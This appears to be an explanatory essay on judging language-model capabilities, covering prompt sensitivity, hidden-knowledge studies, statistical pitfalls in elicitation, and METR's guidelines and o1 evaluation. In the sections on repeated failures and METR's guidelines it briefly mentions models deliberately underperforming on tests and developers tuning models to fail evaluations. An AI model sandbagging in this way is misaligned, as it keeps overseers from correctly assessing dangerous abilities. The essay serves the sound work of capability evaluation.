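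When judging a model's ability, it matters most whether a mistake is deliberate or comes from the author's ignorance. If it is deliberate, the model has the knowledge and could state it through another character, but changing the character won't help if the author is ignorant. A mistake meant as a coded message doesn't show whether the model knows the answer. Marks and colleagues attribute one famous error, miscounting the letter R in "strawberry", to the model's own ignorance. A model receives text as tokens, not single letters, so it has no direct access to a word's spelling.

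The simplest way to tell a deliberate mistake from ignorance is to ask the same question with a different character. When Kauvar's model played a preschooler, the character claimed not to know the square root of 27, but the graduate student it played gave the answer, so the model was able to produce it. If the graduate student had failed too, the result would have been inconclusive, because that character might also have been a poor choice.

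The surrounding text can also help to explain a wrong answer. In a 2020 dialogue in a text-adventure game that ran on GPT-3, a player asked a character called Stephen Hawking how many cookies there were on three plates with one cookie each. The opening text described Hawking as very smart, but he answered eight. The model then wrote the player's next line, which corrected Hawking and gave the answer as three. The model may have written Hawking as confused, or "eight" may have been an unlucky draw that the next line corrected. Running the scene many times, with Hawking and with other characters, would help to decide. If the mistake was part of the character, it should be more common for Hawking than for the others.

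A newer case from Marks and colleagues is harder to classify. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it confirmed the sum in its written reasoning but began its reply by calling it incorrect, then corrected itself and apologised. The model clearly knew the sum, but no sensible author would have wanted the character to behave this way. Marks and colleagues suspect that the model had learned two conflicting things about the Assistant: that it is knowledgeable, and that it answers "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, perhaps because they look like trick questions. So a model can make a mistake because it plays a character badly, even when it has the relevant knowledge.

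### Knowledge that repeated sampling misses

Researchers can also look for an answer inside the network. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether models hold facts that they don't express. They defined knowledge by ranking. For a question $q$, let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde{a}$, and let $S$ be some method of scoring answers with the model. The model's knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

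$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\,[\,S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\,].$$

Gekhman and colleagues compared two kinds of score for ranking a model's answers. External scores use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, such as the probability that it would write the answer. For the internal score, they trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's activations whether an answer was correct. They then rated how well each score ranked the answers, where 1 means that it ranked every correct answer above every wrong one. They say that a model has hidden knowledge if the internal score ranks answers better than any external one.

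The study tested three open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about authors, spouses, record labels and manufacturers, with 1,000 sampled answers per question. The internal score showed more knowledge than any external score in all three models. The gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers then added the correct answer to the list. In 9% of the questions, the internal score ranked it above every wrong candidate, even though the model had never produced it. An evaluator who saw 1,000 wrong answers would probably have concluded that the model didn't know the answer.

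There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Recognising a correct answer in a list is easier than recalling it, for models as for people. The classifier was also trained on about 2,000 other questions with known answers, so the test used information beyond the model's own output. And Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording for each question. Another prompt might have produced some of the missing answers, which would support the view that the failures were due to the prompts but would also mean the knowledge was less deeply hidden.

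*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports a related result for much larger models. It uses 4 million responses from 13 models to distinguish facts a model has not stored from facts it has stored but fails to recall. By its measure, GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had stored 95–98% of the facts in the benchmark, and many errors that looked like missing knowledge were failures of recall. These failures were more common for obscure facts and for reversed questions, such as asking for a woman's son when the usual question asks for the son's mother. Letting the models reason before answering corrected a substantial share of these failures. This supports the view for factual questions, but a model may store every fact a task requires and still be unable to do it.

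### Two older demonstrations

Much of the support for this view came from cases where a new prompt raised a poor score. Two of the best known involve models that developers replaced long ago, and they are now mainly of historical interest.

One example is the translation experiment by Reynolds and McDonell. They argued that solved examples mainly help a model locate a task it has already learned, in which case a well-chosen description should work as well. They tried a prompt that gave a French phrase followed by the words "the masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English". The table compares its BLEU scores with those of their other prompts on two versions of GPT-3.

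| Prompt | Examples | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Language names and colons | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Language names and colons | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

With no examples, the "masterful translator" prompt scored higher than OpenAI's format did with ten. On the larger version of the model, adding ten examples to the plain colon prompt raised its score by only 0.1 points, as one would expect if the examples served mainly to identify the task. The flattering description of the translator doesn't seem to have been essential, though, because the colon prompt did slightly better than the translator prompt on that version.

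Reynolds and McDonell could not rule out that larger numbers of examples teach a model something. OpenAI had reported a score of 38.3 for the larger version with 64 examples, higher than any score in the table, but limits on OpenAI's service prevented them from repeating that test. Their repeats of OpenAI's other tests mostly scored lower than the original figures, so the 38.3 isn't strictly comparable with their own scores.

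The other demonstration is from 2022. Suzgun and colleagues took some of the hardest tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, and gave them to Google's PaLM models with prompts that included written-out reasoning. This subset became known as BIG-Bench Hard. One task, Web of Lies, describes a chain of people who comment on each other's honesty. For example, Anna lies, Ben says that Anna tells the truth, and Carla says that Ben lies. Does Carla tell the truth? (She does.)

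With the standard prompt, PaLM models of every size scored about 50%, no better than guessing. An evaluator might have concluded that language models could not do the task and that making them larger would not help. With a chain-of-thought prompt and no extra training, the smallest model still scored about 45%, but accuracy rose with size and the largest reached nearly 100%.

The smallest model failed even though it had the same kind of prompt as the largest. If the examples of reasoning had supplied the whole ability, they should have helped every model, so the larger models must have contributed something that the standard prompt had not brought out. Many current models write out such reasoning without being asked, which makes this particular gap much less likely to mislead anyone now.

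### Content that models produce only on request

More recent evidence concerns what models leave out when nobody asks for it. Shigemura (2026), in *Learned but Not Expressed*, looked for stories and advice in which a problem disappears through divine intervention, unexplained coincidence or some other cause without a mechanism. He wrote ten scenarios, such as a resource shortage or a conflict between people, and turned each into a request for a story and a request for practical advice. He ran these 20 prompts five times on each of three models: GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

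None of the 300 replies contained a supernatural or unexplained solution, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 1.2%. In separate trials, Shigemura asked the models directly for examples of such solutions. GPT-5.2 Instant supplied them in 25 of 30 trials, Claude in 26 and Gemini in 24. Someone who read only the 300 replies might have thought that the models could not produce such plots.

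The study is a weak test of the general claim. Shigemura added the direct requests later, without a preregistered plan, and used them only to check that the models could produce the material. He classified the replies alone and did not count doubtful cases. He also used the models through their public websites, where companies can change the version or the hidden instructions. The 300 replies came from only 20 prompts, so they are less independent than the confidence interval requires. Listing examples of miraculous rescues is also easier than writing a story that uses one.

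The models in this study had not failed a test, because an ordinary request for a story doesn't call for a miracle. The result shows that a model can leave something out completely by default, even when it produces it most of the time if asked directly.

### How far the argument reaches

In most of these cases, a model failed or seemed to lack an ability, and someone later found evidence that the ability was there. Cammarata supplied a prompt that worked, Suzgun and colleagues supplied written reasoning, and Gekhman and colleagues supplied measurements from inside the network. The failures alone were compatible with the ability but were not evidence for it.

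The same argument can be made without evidence that a better prompt exists. Suppose a small chat model without tools fails to find the two prime factors of a 600-digit number. A defender of the view could reply that another prompt might work, and would be right that one failure doesn't prove the model cannot do the task. But the same reply applies to any task and any model, including one with random weights, so it can't make one ability more likely than another. An evaluator who thought the ability 50% likely before the test has no reason to raise that estimate after the failure, and usually has some reason to lower it.

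## The view that an ability which depends on the right prompt counts for less

Critics give a model less credit for an ability that appears only with the right prompt than for one that appears whenever somebody asks. One reason is that searching for a better prompt can make a model look more capable than it is, because the person searching may put part of the answer into the prompt or stop at a lucky result. Another is that even a real success may be of little use to people who don't know the prompt that produced it.

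### What the prompt contributes

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) describe a user who writes "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and a model that replies "57". The reply is correct, but it is no evidence that the model can add, because the user supplied the answer.

Few prompts state the answer outright, but a prompt can still give part of it away. Calling a puzzle a trick question, for example, suggests that the obvious answer is wrong. Feedback can also supply information. Suppose a model guesses on yes-or-no questions and switches its answer whenever someone asks "Are you sure?" If the evaluator asks this only after wrong answers, the model will score 100%, even though only the evaluator knew the answers.

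Nostalgebraist pointed out in the 2021 essay *larger language models may disappoint you* that choosing even one reasonable prompt takes some human knowledge of language. Improving it takes more, because a person has to diagnose each failure and think of alternatives. The test then measures what the essay calls a "(human + machine) super-system". Nostalgebraist accepted that a prompt which worked on every variation of a task would be convincing evidence of ability. But comparisons between models could still be unfair. If a researcher spends a week on prompts for a large model and five minutes on those for a small one, part of the difference in their scores comes from the extra time.

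### Choosing the best of twenty prompts

A prompt that contains no hints can still give a false impression if an evaluator chose it for its score. Suppose 20 prompts each have a true accuracy of 50%, meaning that each would get half the answers right over an unlimited supply of similar questions. The evaluator tries all of them on the same 100 questions. Luck alone makes each score vary, with a standard deviation of

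$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05,$$

or five percentage points. A single prompt will score 60% or more only about 3% of the time. But the highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected score of the best prompt is

$$50\% + 1.87 \times 5\% \approx 59\%.$$

The chance that at least one of the 20 prompts scores 60% or more is about 44%. An evaluator who reports only the highest-scoring one will seem to have found a prompt nine points better than the others, even though all 20 are equally good.

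The calculation assumes that the prompts' errors are independent. In practice, different prompts often fail on the same hard questions, which makes the inflation smaller. If all 20 prompts produced identical answers, there would be no inflation. Using more questions also reduces it. With 1,000 questions instead of 100, the best prompt would score about 53%.

A separate test set removes the inflation. The winning prompt was the luckiest on the first 100 questions, but that luck does not carry over to 100 new ones. Its expected score there is 50% again, though any single result will still vary by about five points. If some prompts are really better than others, the real improvement will show up on the new questions. The evaluator must choose the prompt before using the new questions, because picking the best of several scores on the test set would bring the inflation back.

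### A claim that no failure can refute

Critics also object that if defenders blame every failure on the prompt, no test can count against the claim that a model can do a task.

This objection is fair when the claim is only that a working prompt exists, but it doesn't apply to a more specific claim, such as "With this prompt, the model will solve at least 80 of 100 new problems." If the model solves 55, the claim is false for those 100 problems and probably false for the whole class. Success with another prompt wouldn't make it true, because the claim was about this one.

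Researchers often acknowledge that a better prompt might exist. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compared people with AI systems on abstract puzzles, using prompts close to those of an earlier evaluation. It notes that other prompts may bring out stronger performance, a caveat that would apply to any negative result.

Nostalgebraist ran into this problem with GPT-3. With 10 to 100 solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had fine-tuned on each task. Either the prompts failed to bring out most of GPT-3's ability or the extra size had added very little, and nostalgebraist thought that no amount of prompting could show which. In a later note in the essay, nostalgebraist partly withdrew this claim. Researchers had already found a way to tune prompts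 by training, which made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size, though nostalgebraist knew of no such result for a model as large as GPT-3. Other methods may therefore be able to test a claim that ordinary prompting cannot.

### What ordinary users get

An ability that depends on an unknown prompt is worth very little to most people, who type a question in their own words and get the model's default performance. They can't know in advance which wording will work, and if two wordings produce conflicting answers, they can't tell which is right unless they already know the answer.

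Some evaluators design their tests with such users in mind. Harding and Sharadin report that Liang and colleagues used the same prompting method for every model in HELM, a large 2022 comparison of language models. Liang and colleagues knew that other prompts would give better results and might change the ranking, but they regarded prompts as part of users' behaviour. Harding and Sharadin reply that what users can do with a model is a different question from what the model can do.

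A user who has seen a model succeed once may also expect too much of it. *Performance and Competence*, a blog post, describes the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that when a person performs a difficult task, observers can reasonably assume she can do many others like it, but they can't assume the same of a machine.

Nostalgebraist came to a similar view after reading tens of thousands of samples from GPT models. A student who gets half the questions right on a mathematics test has usually learned some of the methods. A language model might get the same score because it can handle "find X" but not "solve for X", or because it is playing a student who makes one mistake and then repeats it to stay in character. Nostalgebraist therefore found it hard to say that any language model had a definite capability, and saw only different failures with different probabilities. These are one reader's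 impressions of GPT-3 and smaller models, and nostalgebraist no longer fully endorsed the draft by the time it was published.

### Davis's retest of the nonsense questions

A prompt that corrects one failure may cause others. In 2020, Nick Cammarata's "yo be real" prompt got GPT-3 to object to nonsense questions, but Sabeti's longer version also made it reject some sensible ones. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a 2022 post by rictic on the LessWrong forum, used a prompt that told GPT-3 to reply "yo be real" to nonsense and to answer questions about things that had actually happened.

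Ernest Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was really separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. If so, it would also reply "yo be real" to questions that were unusual but meaningful. He also saw a flaw in the prompt, because people might say "yo be real" to a sensible question if nobody could expect them to know the answer.

Davis therefore allowed three replies. GPT-3 was to answer if it knew the answer, write "I don't know" if the question was meaningful but it didn't know, and write "yo be real" if the question was pure nonsense. He included an example question for each reply: who wrote the Gettysburg Address, who Abraham Lincoln's barber was during his presidency, and how many pieces of sound there are in a typical cumulonimbus cloud.

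He then asked 25 questions and published the result of every one.

| GPT-3's reply | Number | Examples of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| "Yo be real" | 4 | Are there as many muses as planets in the solar system? Are there any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand? |
| "I don't know" | 14 | Can someone put a tomato on top of their driver's license? Does anyone in Minneapolis play the clarinet? |
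| A correct answer | 5 | Did Charlemagne ever drink wine? Does Lady Gaga own Radio City Music Hall? |
| A wrong answer | 2 | Will there be a solar eclipse visible in Buffalo on April 7, 2024? |

Three of the four questions that GPT-3 rejected as nonsense were meaningful; the fourth asked for the name of the prophet Amos's pet lobster. Davis considered four of the "I don't know" questions quite easy, including whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*, and another four harder but answerable from general knowledge. (He listed a fifth as easy, but his transcript shows that GPT-3 answered it, wrongly.) One of the correct answers may have been luck, because GPT-3 correctly predicted an eclipse in Buffalo on 8 April 2024 but also predicted one on 7 April.

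Davis concluded that GPT-3 seemed to do better than chance at telling the three categories apart, but that the sample was very small and the model was "certainly not reliable". His prediction was correct in three cases. Still, GPT-3 called only about one in eight of the meaningful questions nonsense, fewer than his suspicion might suggest. Nearly all the questions were meaningful, so the test shows little about how well the model recognised nonsense.

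Davis also tried some of the questions with rictic's original prompt. GPT-3 still replied "yo be real" to the same questions, but gave wrong answers where it had written "I don't know" with the new prompt. The "I don't know" option had therefore made the replies more honest without hiding correct answers to those questions. The rejections of sensible questions support the critics better, because GPT-3 would hardly have written "yo be real" if no prompt had suggested it.

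### The broader criticism by Marcus and Davis

Davis had already criticised GPT-3 with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an MIT Technology Review article, Marcus and Davis (2020) argued that the model had no idea what it was talking about. They published the results of 157 tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. OpenAI had refused them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests. He ran all of them at temperature zero and all but nine at 0.7 as well, so a single unlucky draw is unlikely to explain most of the failures.

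The tests can't show how often GPT-3 failed in general. Marcus and Davis designed them to be difficult and said they were not a representative sample. They first tried their questions on a game that used a version of GPT-3, dropped those it answered reasonably, and kept no record of the ones they dropped. Choosing questions because a model fails on them lowers its score, just as choosing prompts because they succeed raises it. Davis published more tests in 2022 as *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*. He described them as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure" and left out about ten correct answers to variations on one story.

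In the same year, the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that later models had corrected most of the errors on Marcus's lists. Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given example correctly, but that he saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander took this to be Marcus's central claim. Whether a correction comes from a new model or a new prompt, it leaves the same doubt about the underlying problem. In both cases, new questions of the same kind are a better test than the old list.

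### Firestone on fair comparisons

Both sides rely on the distinction between competence and performance. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) shows how psychologists use it. Babies stare longer at a puppet show when an object floats in the air than when it rests on a surface, which suggests they know that objects fall. They drop their toys as if they didn't know this, apparently because they have poor control of their hands.

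The same approach can confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up around people don't learn to speak, but that may be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Because signing removed the obvious obstacle, his failure to learn grammar was much stronger evidence of a missing ability than a failure to speak would have been.

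Firestone recommends giving machines human limitations, giving people the limitations of machines, or using different tests for each. In one set of experiments, people identified objects from small pieces of photographs, and their accuracy dropped suddenly once the pieces shrank below a critical size. The accuracy of image-recognition systems fell gradually, but the researchers had selected the pieces by testing people. When Funke and colleagues selected pieces by testing machines, the machines' accuracy also dropped suddenly. By analogy, a prompt that looks strange to people might still be a fair test of a language model.

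It isn't always clear whether a difficulty is an obstacle to showing an ability or part of the ability itself. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* describes a dispute about puzzles in which a model must continue a pattern of letters. Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or beat the average person. Lewis and Mitchell then found that the models did worse with a shuffled alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version required counting letters, which models do badly without a tool such as a program interpreter. A prompt that helps with counting is fair if counting is merely an obstacle, but if counting is part of the ability being tested, the prompt supplies some of that ability.

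### Harding and Sharadin on trying

Harding and Sharadin think that most people in machine learning already use a definition of capability like the one behind the view that failed prompts prove little: a model can do a task if it succeeds reliably under some set of conditions. They object that this gives credit for coincidences, as in the case of the model told to output 57. Their own definition adds that the model must succeed when it "tries". Roughly, a model has a capability if there are background conditions $B$, including the prompt, such that

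$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt}, B) \geq \theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the required level of reliability.

Without assuming that models have intentions, Harding and Sharadin count a reply as an attempt if the best explanation of it is that the model was doing the task. They suggest a two-part test. The reply should change when the evaluator changes the question in a way that matters to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24, but not when the evaluator changes only the wording, such as replacing "+" with "plus". Evaluators then set aside the replies that were not attempts and look at how often the rest were correct. If they have to set aside most replies, the remaining evidence is weak.

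This definition separates two ways a prompt can help. Solved examples may mainly make a model more likely to attempt the task, while chain of thought may make an attempt more likely to succeed. The definition also requires success over many questions. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) similarly defines capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar test questions, so neither one success nor one failure is enough to show whether a model has a capability.

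### A model with one odd prompt

Suppose a chat model can balance nearly all new chemical equations when the prompt begins with a recipe for onion soup, but fails with any other opening.

On Firestone's account, the model probably has the competence. The recipe contains no chemical equations, so the model can't have learned to balance them from it, and the recipe must have removed some obstacle. If the model failed even with the recipe on equations that weren't in common textbooks, Firestone would have good reason to treat the failure as a real limit.

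Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, the result depends on how the recipe is classified. One set of background conditions is enough, so the model passes their test if the recipe is a fixed background condition. If the recipe is instead part of the input that an evaluator may vary, the model doesn't pass, because it fails when the soup is replaced with a stew, a change that has nothing to do with chemistry.

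How much such an ability counts depends on where people will use the model. Harding and Sharadin distinguish a general capability from a "deployment-specific" one, and recommend testing only changes that the model could encounter in the setting of interest. For example, a model may be able to balance equations only when its prompt includes a recipe. A company's product can then balance them if the company puts the recipe into every system prompt, but not if users write their own prompts without it, even though the weights are the same.

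### The replies, and the question each side is answering

Critics of this view point out that people also need clear instructions. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in complicated sentences. According to *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen gave models a few examples in the prompt, they did as well as people or better.

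Human scores also depend on test conditions. *H-ARC* (2024) measured how well people solved puzzles from a well-known reasoning test, and notes that different pay, time pressure or participants could have changed the average. It describes the average as what a paid worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website typically achieves at the study's rate of pay. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that critics often compare machines with an inflated idea of what people can do.

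This reply is persuasive for ordinary instructions and a few examples, which any careful user could write. It is less persuasive for the onion soup recipe, because nobody needs a soup recipe to do chemistry.

Another reply is that an ability which depends on the right prompt can still matter for misuse. Skilled attackers will try many prompts and can share one that works, so the average user's experience is a poor guide to what they could do with a model. Harding and Sharadin accept a lower standard of reliability for harmful capabilities, because even one situation in which a model produces hate speech may be a concern. An assessment of misuse must still account for prompts that leak answers, because the model has added little if the attacker has to supply the dangerous knowledge in the prompt.

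Critics mostly ask what a person without special knowledge of the model will get from it and how reliably one success predicts others, while defenders ask what the model can produce for someone who knows how to prompt it. Both could be right about the onion soup model. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters ...*, Steven Pinker also interpreted the tests by Marcus and Davis as evidence about whether human language works like GPT-3. For that purpose, a failure that no person would make is informative even if another prompt would prevent it.

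### How to tell whether the prompt supplied the answer

The simplest check is to keep the prompt and change the question so that the correct answer changes. A model told to output 57 will still write "57" when the sum becomes 24 + 34. If the prompt instead asks for a random number between 50 and 60, the model may get the sum right by luck, but its answer will vary when the evaluator repeats or rewords the question.

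A much weaker model can serve as a control. If it does equally well with the same prompt, the prompt probably contains most of what the task requires. The written-out reasoning in the BIG-Bench Hard prompts passes this check, because it did not help the smallest PaLM model with Web of Lies. The person who writes the prompt and decides when to try again should not know the answers, to prevent hints and selective feedback.

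New questions can also expose memorised answers. Harding and Sharadin cite evidence that GPT-4 had largely memorised a published set of cause-and-effect problems, so a high score on that set would be little evidence that it can reason about causes. Changing the prompt while keeping the same questions would not have revealed the memorisation.

Some tasks don't allow all of these checks. In translation, as Harding and Sharadin note, almost any change to the text can change the correct answer, so an evaluator can't test whether the model ignores irrelevant changes. The evaluator can still test the model on new texts and compare it with a weaker model.

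## The view that absence can be inferred after a stated effort

Some decisions depend on whether a model lacks an ability. For instance, a company may have promised not to release a model that can carry out a cyberattack without human help. If the model fails every test of this ability, the company still has to decide whether to release it. It can't wait until someone has tried every prompt, and it can't rely on what ordinary users get from the model, because attackers will try harder.

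Evaluators who advise on such decisions usually hold that a failure is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when the methods they tried were more likely to reveal it. Someone looking for a key in a desk can reasonably conclude that it isn't there after checking every drawer, but not after checking only one. On this view, a claim that a model cannot do something is incomplete unless it describes the elicitation effort, including the methods, the number of attempts, the computing power and the expert time.

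### How much several failures prove

The Bayesian calculation for one failed prompt extends to several methods. Suppose again that an evaluator starts out thinking it 50% likely that a model has an ability, and that a model without it always fails. She tries a series of methods, such as a rewritten prompt, a set of solved examples and a new scaffold, and each has a 40% chance of revealing the ability if it is present. If the methods are independent, a model with the ability fails all of the first $n$ with probability $0.6^n$, so the probability that it has the ability after $n$ failures is

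$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6^n}{0.5 \times 0.6^n + 0.5} = \frac{0.6^n}{0.6^n + 1}.$$

One failure leaves 37.5%, three leave about 18%, and five about 7%.

In practice, methods are rarely independent. If a model fails because nobody has told it how to call a tool, twenty rewordings of the task will all fail for the same reason. To allow for this, suppose there is a 30% chance that no method of the kind she is using could reveal the ability. A model with the ability then fails all $n$ times with probability $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.6^n$.

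| Failed methods | Chance that the ability is present, if the methods are independent | The same, with a 30% chance that no such method could work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 37.5% | 42% |
| 3 | 18% | 31% |
| 5 | 7% | 26% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 23% |

In the last column, further failures hardly change the estimate, which can never fall below 23%. To get below that, the evaluator needs a different kind of method. Many methods could fail together if, for example, the model deliberately underperformed on tests.

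These numbers are invented. An evaluator rarely knows how likely a method is to reveal an ability, so the calculation mainly shows which assumptions her conclusion depends on.

### No success in 100 runs

An evaluator can also run the same configuration many times, which answers a narrower question. If the true success rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of no success in 100 runs is $(1-p)^{100}$. This chance is 5% when $p$ is about 3%:

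$$(1 - p)^{100} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03.$$

If all 100 attempts fail, the evaluator can state with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3%. This bound applies only to the configuration tested, so the success rate could be higher with another prompt.

A rate of 3% may also be too high. An attacker who can make 100 attempts has about a 95% chance of at least one success, which may be enough if he can tell which attempt worked.

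METR, a research nonprofit that assesses whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, addresses this in an example protocol for testing how well models act on their own. An evaluator who wants to show that a model is below some threshold runs every task and calculates a 95% confidence interval. If the interval includes the threshold, she either runs all the tasks again or treats the model as above the threshold. She must also correct for stopping early, because repeating a test until the result is favorable makes a favorable result by chance more likely. In METR's experience, identical runs can give very different results.

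### METR's elicitation guidelines

In March 2024, METR published guidelines for the elicitation that should come before such a test. The guidelines are meant for estimating what a model could do after a plausible amount of further work, without the evaluator having to do all of it. Thieves could fine-tune a stolen model, and the users of a popular one will try many prompts. A developer might also have adjusted a model so that it fails the test tasks but keeps most of the underlying ability.

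The evaluators begin with basic elicitation. They fine-tune the model at least enough for it to follow instructions and use tools, and they give it the best scaffold available. At a minimum, the model must be able to write out its reasoning, run commands on a computer and see the results, and handle tasks too long for its context window. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, the evaluators use the one that performs best.

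Next, they run the model on a development set, a group of tasks on which they may make as many improvements as they like. They look for the most important causes of failure and sort them into three types.

| Type of failure | Definition | Example | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A simple fix would work for almost any task | A bug cuts off the end of the instructions | Repair it |
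| Real | There is no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Count it as a failure |
| Tradeoff | A fix for this task might cause problems on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Repair it, or count it as a failure after trying to fix it on the development set |

The evaluators fix what they can and run the tasks again. They may stop once they have dealt with every spurious failure and every other major type of failure, or if they have dealt with the five most important causes and new ones keep appearing.

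The evaluators use the test set only after this. If a failure on it is spurious, they can fix the cause and rerun the task, correct the mistake and let the model continue from that point, or count the run as a success. The last option is generous, because the model might have failed later for another reason. They don't correct real failures at this stage, because that would tune the model to the test set.

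The evaluators then check for red flags. Scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on the same task may point to an ambiguous instruction, a crash or a lucky guess. Failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the improvements work only on the tasks the evaluators used to develop them. METR treats a total lowered by rerunning or excluding runs as evidence that someone is gaming the evaluation.

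Finally, a third party can read the transcripts of the test runs to confirm that every failed run has an explanation, and that the evaluators either tried to fix that kind of failure or had an acceptable reason not to. The evaluators also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. Ideally, METR would have another team try to improve it.

This declaration is the guidelines' answer to the objection that another prompt might always work. METR accepts that another team trying 100 strategies might find one that brings a large gain within a week. Evaluators don't have to rule this out, as long as they know of no approach that would predictably bring a large gain. The same standard appears in METR's protocol as the question of whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the score.

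The protocol also adjusts the measured score for gains that later elicitation might bring. A model that falls far short of a dangerous level therefore gives better grounds for reassurance than one that falls just short, even if both fail the same dangerous task.

### Failures that suit a chat assistant

Many of the spurious failures on METR's list would be reasonable behavior for the Assistant in an ordinary conversation. A model with a working web browser writes that, as a language model, it can't use the internet. Another does part of a task and suggests that someone else finish it, or only describes the remaining steps. Some models assume that a human is doing part of the work, or wait for approval from a person who isn't there.

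A chat model may fail a task because it keeps acting as the Assistant when there is no user to reply. Such a failure shows that the persona doesn't suit the test, and it is weak evidence about whether the model could do the task.

METR gives three criteria for calling a failure of this kind spurious: an attentive person without special expertise could notice and correct it, evaluators could train GPT-4 to recognise it accurately, and it happens repeatedly and mostly in the same direction, as when a model always expects tasks to be easier than they are. Errors that vary in direction are more likely to reflect a real limit.

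Even with these criteria, the boundaries are hard to draw. METR classes giving up on a task with plenty of tokens left as a spurious failure, giving up too easily on a particular approach as a tradeoff, and getting distracted from the goal as a real limitation. Two careful evaluators could easily classify the same transcript differently and report different scores.

METR acknowledged that when it published the guidelines, it had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method, and no experiment had confirmed that the three types were natural categories. It described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". METR's *Autonomy Evals Guide* adds that correcting failures takes a lot of labor and that misclassifying them can make the final estimate too low or too high.

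In August 2024, METR used the categories in a preliminary evaluation of GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, on 77 tasks. Of 152 failed runs, it classified 78 as spurious, 68 as real and 6 as tradeoffs. METR considered the spurious failures easy to fix, so by its count, treating every failure as evidence of inability would have been a mistake in more than half of the cases.

### The case of o1

The following month, METR tested o1-preview and o1-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. Neither did better than the best public model METR had tested, but METR reported that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities".

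METR then tested an early version of the full o1 model, and OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) summarizes the results. With a simple scaffold, o1 seemed to do worse than a public model. METR adapted the scaffold, in part by having o1 choose among six options at each step. With these changes, o1 performed about as well as people who had two hours for each attempt, and better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had with the simple scaffold. An evaluator who stopped after the first scaffold would have ranked the models differently, although part of o1's lead may come from the extra work METR put into it.

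METR did not consider the higher result a good upper bound either. A little work on the scaffold had already improved the result a lot, so more work might improve it further. METR also thought about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, including cases where o1 used the tools incorrectly. OpenAI had not told METR which tool formats it had used in training. o1 also solved a reasoning task that no public model had solved in METR's tests.

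Suppose a model fails 60 of 100 runs and 42 of those failures, or 70%, are spurious. The measured score is 40%. It would be 82% if every repaired run succeeded, and 61% if half of them did. The evaluator can't tell which figure is closest without making the repairs.

OpenAI used special post-training, scaffolds and prompts in its own tests, but it too called the results a lower bound, because other prompts, longer runs or more fine-tuning could bring out more capability. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British governments' AI safety institutes, described their joint test of o1 as a partial assessment.

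METR could still see likely ways to raise the score, so by the evaluators' own standard it had not done enough to infer that o1 lacked dangerous abilities. None of this proves that o1 had them.

### METR's later practice

METR's elicitation effort has varied between evaluations. In its June 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models, METR spent about one working day on elicitation per model, less than it had spent on some earlier ones, and warned that other scaffolds might work much better. Because METR reported this, readers can take it into account when they judge a low score.

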